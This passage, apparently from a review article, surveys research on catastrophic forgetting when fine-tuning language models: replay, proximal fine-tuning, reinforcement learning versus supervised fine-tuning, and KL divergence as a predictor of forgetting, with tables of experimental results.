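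Another approach is to limit how far training shifts the model's output probabilities. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) do this with a technique borrowed from reinforcement learning. They report that it matched ordinary fine-tuning in-domain and did better out of domain in experiments on mathematics, human values and multimodal tasks. The method leaves all the weights free to change, so this result is evidence that freezing weights isn't necessary for this kind of benefit.

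### Mixing in other data

Fine-tuning data usually contain nothing that rewards the model for keeping its old abilities. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. If all the training examples show the new behaviour, the best fit gives the old one a weight of zero, even though the model could represent both. Adding examples of the old behaviour to the training data, a method called *replay*, prevents this.

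Very little replay may be enough, as Bethune and colleagues found with 1% of pretraining text. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that replay in the small English and Spanish models prevented the forgetting that a high learning rate otherwise causes. With that rate, the model reached the target loss in fewer steps.

Replay can also help when most of the weights are frozen. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA, which freezes the original weights, could still severely damage instruction-trained Qwen models, even with very small datasets and few steps. They nearly eliminated the damage by changing the training recipe to mix in public text similar to the pretraining data and penalise changes in the model's output probabilities. They made both changes together, so the result in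 the abstract can't be credited to replay alone.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers instead of supplied ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that RL caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same level of performance on the new task.

Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (RL). For supervised fine-tuning, the mathematics answers came from DeepSeek R1 and the science answers from GPT-4o. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best tradeoffs each method could reach between the new skill and earlier abilities. RL improved the new skill with almost no change in earlier abilities, while supervised fine-tuning improved it at their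 expense. On science questions, supervised fine-tuning showed the same tradeoff in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

#### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to the new task have moved from the original model's. They measure this with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For the original model's probabilities P and the tuned model's probabilities Q over possible answers y, it is

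KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

The KL divergence is averaged over prompts from the new task. It is zero when the original and tuned models give the same probabilities, and large when the tuned model rarely gives answers that the original often gave.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, "24" and "twenty-four", and the original model writes the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. One tuned model writes them 90% and 10% of the time. Its KL divergence is

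0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04

Another model has learned from a teacher who prefers words, and writes them 10% and 90% of the time. Its divergence is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36

Both models always answer correctly, but the second has moved much further from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards whichever answers the teacher happened to write. RL reinforces correct answers that the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the starting model.

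Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small image network. Shown a handwritten digit, the network had to name any digit of the same parity (odd or even), so a picture of a 6 had five correct answers. They measured forgetting by how well the network still recognised pictures of clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for RL and supervised training alike. Various measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, and changes in internal activations explained 52% to 55%.

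The next experiment used supervised training on labels constructed to be always correct but as close as possible to the network's original answers. This caused even less forgetting than RL. The result is stronger evidence than the correlation because the experiment changed the distance directly, but it comes from a toy image task. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

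Forgetting is only weakly linked to how much the weights change, which is a problem for the view that robustness comes from leaving weights alone. Shenfeld and colleagues also checked an earlier claim that RL alters only a small part of the network. They found that the apparent sparsity came from rounding in a low-precision number format. At higher precision it disappeared, and the models performed the same. RL can therefore change many of a model's weights and still cause little forgetting.

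#### Doubts about the KL account

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL forgets less, but that forgetting doesn't always follow KL divergence. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL model kept more of its earlier ability than a supervised one despite a larger KL divergence. The theory also has a gap. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under conditions neural networks don't generally meet, RL finds the correct solution with the smallest KL(Q‖P), but their best predictor of forgetting is a different quantity, KL(P‖Q). The two gave similar results in the toy task.

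The size of RL's advantage is also in doubt, because it depends on the learning rates tried for supervised fine-tuning. In their language-model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues tried none below 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the low rate in the MedCalc experiments. Chen and colleagues used a default of 10⁻⁴. The table shows their results for RL and for supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger Llama model. "Loss" is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, so a negative number means an improvement:

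| Model | New task | Supervised gain | Supervised loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
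| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues tried a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ when training models on their own correct answers. This reduced forgetting, but the models fell short on the new task even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues revisited the worst case in the table, Llama on MMLU, and found other settings for supervised fine-tuning that matched RL's gain with essentially no forgetting. At least in that case, the 38.5-point loss came from the settings rather than from supervised learning itself.

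The source of the answers still seems to matter. Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, kept the correct ones and trained on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This matched or beat the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Using answers that the original model had written once, before training began, caused severe forgetting. This is hard to reconcile with the KL account, which implies that the original model's own correct answers should be close to the ideal training data. The high learning rate may have caused the forgetting here too.

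*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in a Qwen model after both learned from another Qwen model's answers. The mismatch between Gemma and its teacher could explain this, though the two students differ in other ways. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that models trained with RL can also forget how to solve some of the mathematics problems they are training on. These losses offset part of their gains on other problems.

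### When the rules change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested a change within the same task. In a card game, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the rule in force. Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning, and used equal computation. These are the OOD scores for the text-only versions:

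| Task | Before | After more supervised fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game (games solved, %) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation (correct steps, %) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

The versions with images gave the same pattern. Supervised fine-tuning had made the model much worse at a task it could already do, the kind of OOD loss that people fear from fine-tuning. But a new rule changes the correct answer, which a move from product reviews to tweets usually doesn't do. A fall to 1.3% suggests the model ignored the new instruction, much as mT5 kept writing English when it should have written Thai.

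RL's gain also depended on letting the model revise its answer repeatedly after feedback from an automatic checker. In the card game, OOD accuracy rose by 5.99 points when training allowed ten rounds of checking, but by 0.48 points when it allowed only one. RL also failed to restore OOD performance when it started from a model with too much supervised training.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute much of supervised fine-tuning's failure to generalize to training prompts that never vary. If every prompt says that a queen counts as 10, the model can learn to answer correctly without using the rule. Varying the instructions in training fixed this without hurting in-distribution performance. With worked reasoning added to the answers, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat RL on their tests, including harder versions of the tasks. Freezing weights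 would still have let the model ignore the rule, so fixing this failure requires different training data.

#### Longer training and better answers

Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics often fails to improve other skills. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found this pattern in most of the models they examined. They concluded that gains carry over better when a model learns from its own outputs, whether by RL or supervised training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak transfer after one pass through about 20,000 mathematics problems. Over eight passes, however, scores on several other skills fell at first, then recovered and rose above the original model's.

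The quality of the answers decided whether training helped or hurt. These are results for Qwen3-14B-Base, with the same training settings in each case:

| Training answers | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning, checked for correct results | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same answers without the long reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
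| NuminaMath, a lower-quality set | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

The number of trainable weights can't explain the difference between a 17.6-point gain in programming and a 17.1-point loss, since the model and settings were the same. Except in mathematics, these scores measure transfer and forgetting, not out-of-distribution accuracy. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and training on long reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

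The eight passes helped partly because they repeated the same problems. With the same number of steps, Ren and colleagues got a science score of 59.9 from eight passes over 2,500 problems and 46.8 from one pass over 20,000. Transfer after one pass was weak, and a smaller learning rate made it weaker. Training for 16 passes at double the rate, held constant, eventually lowered all the scores, including in mathematics. Limiting how much a model changes, by freezing weights or taking small steps, can therefore also keep it from reaching the point where the new training helps in other subjects.
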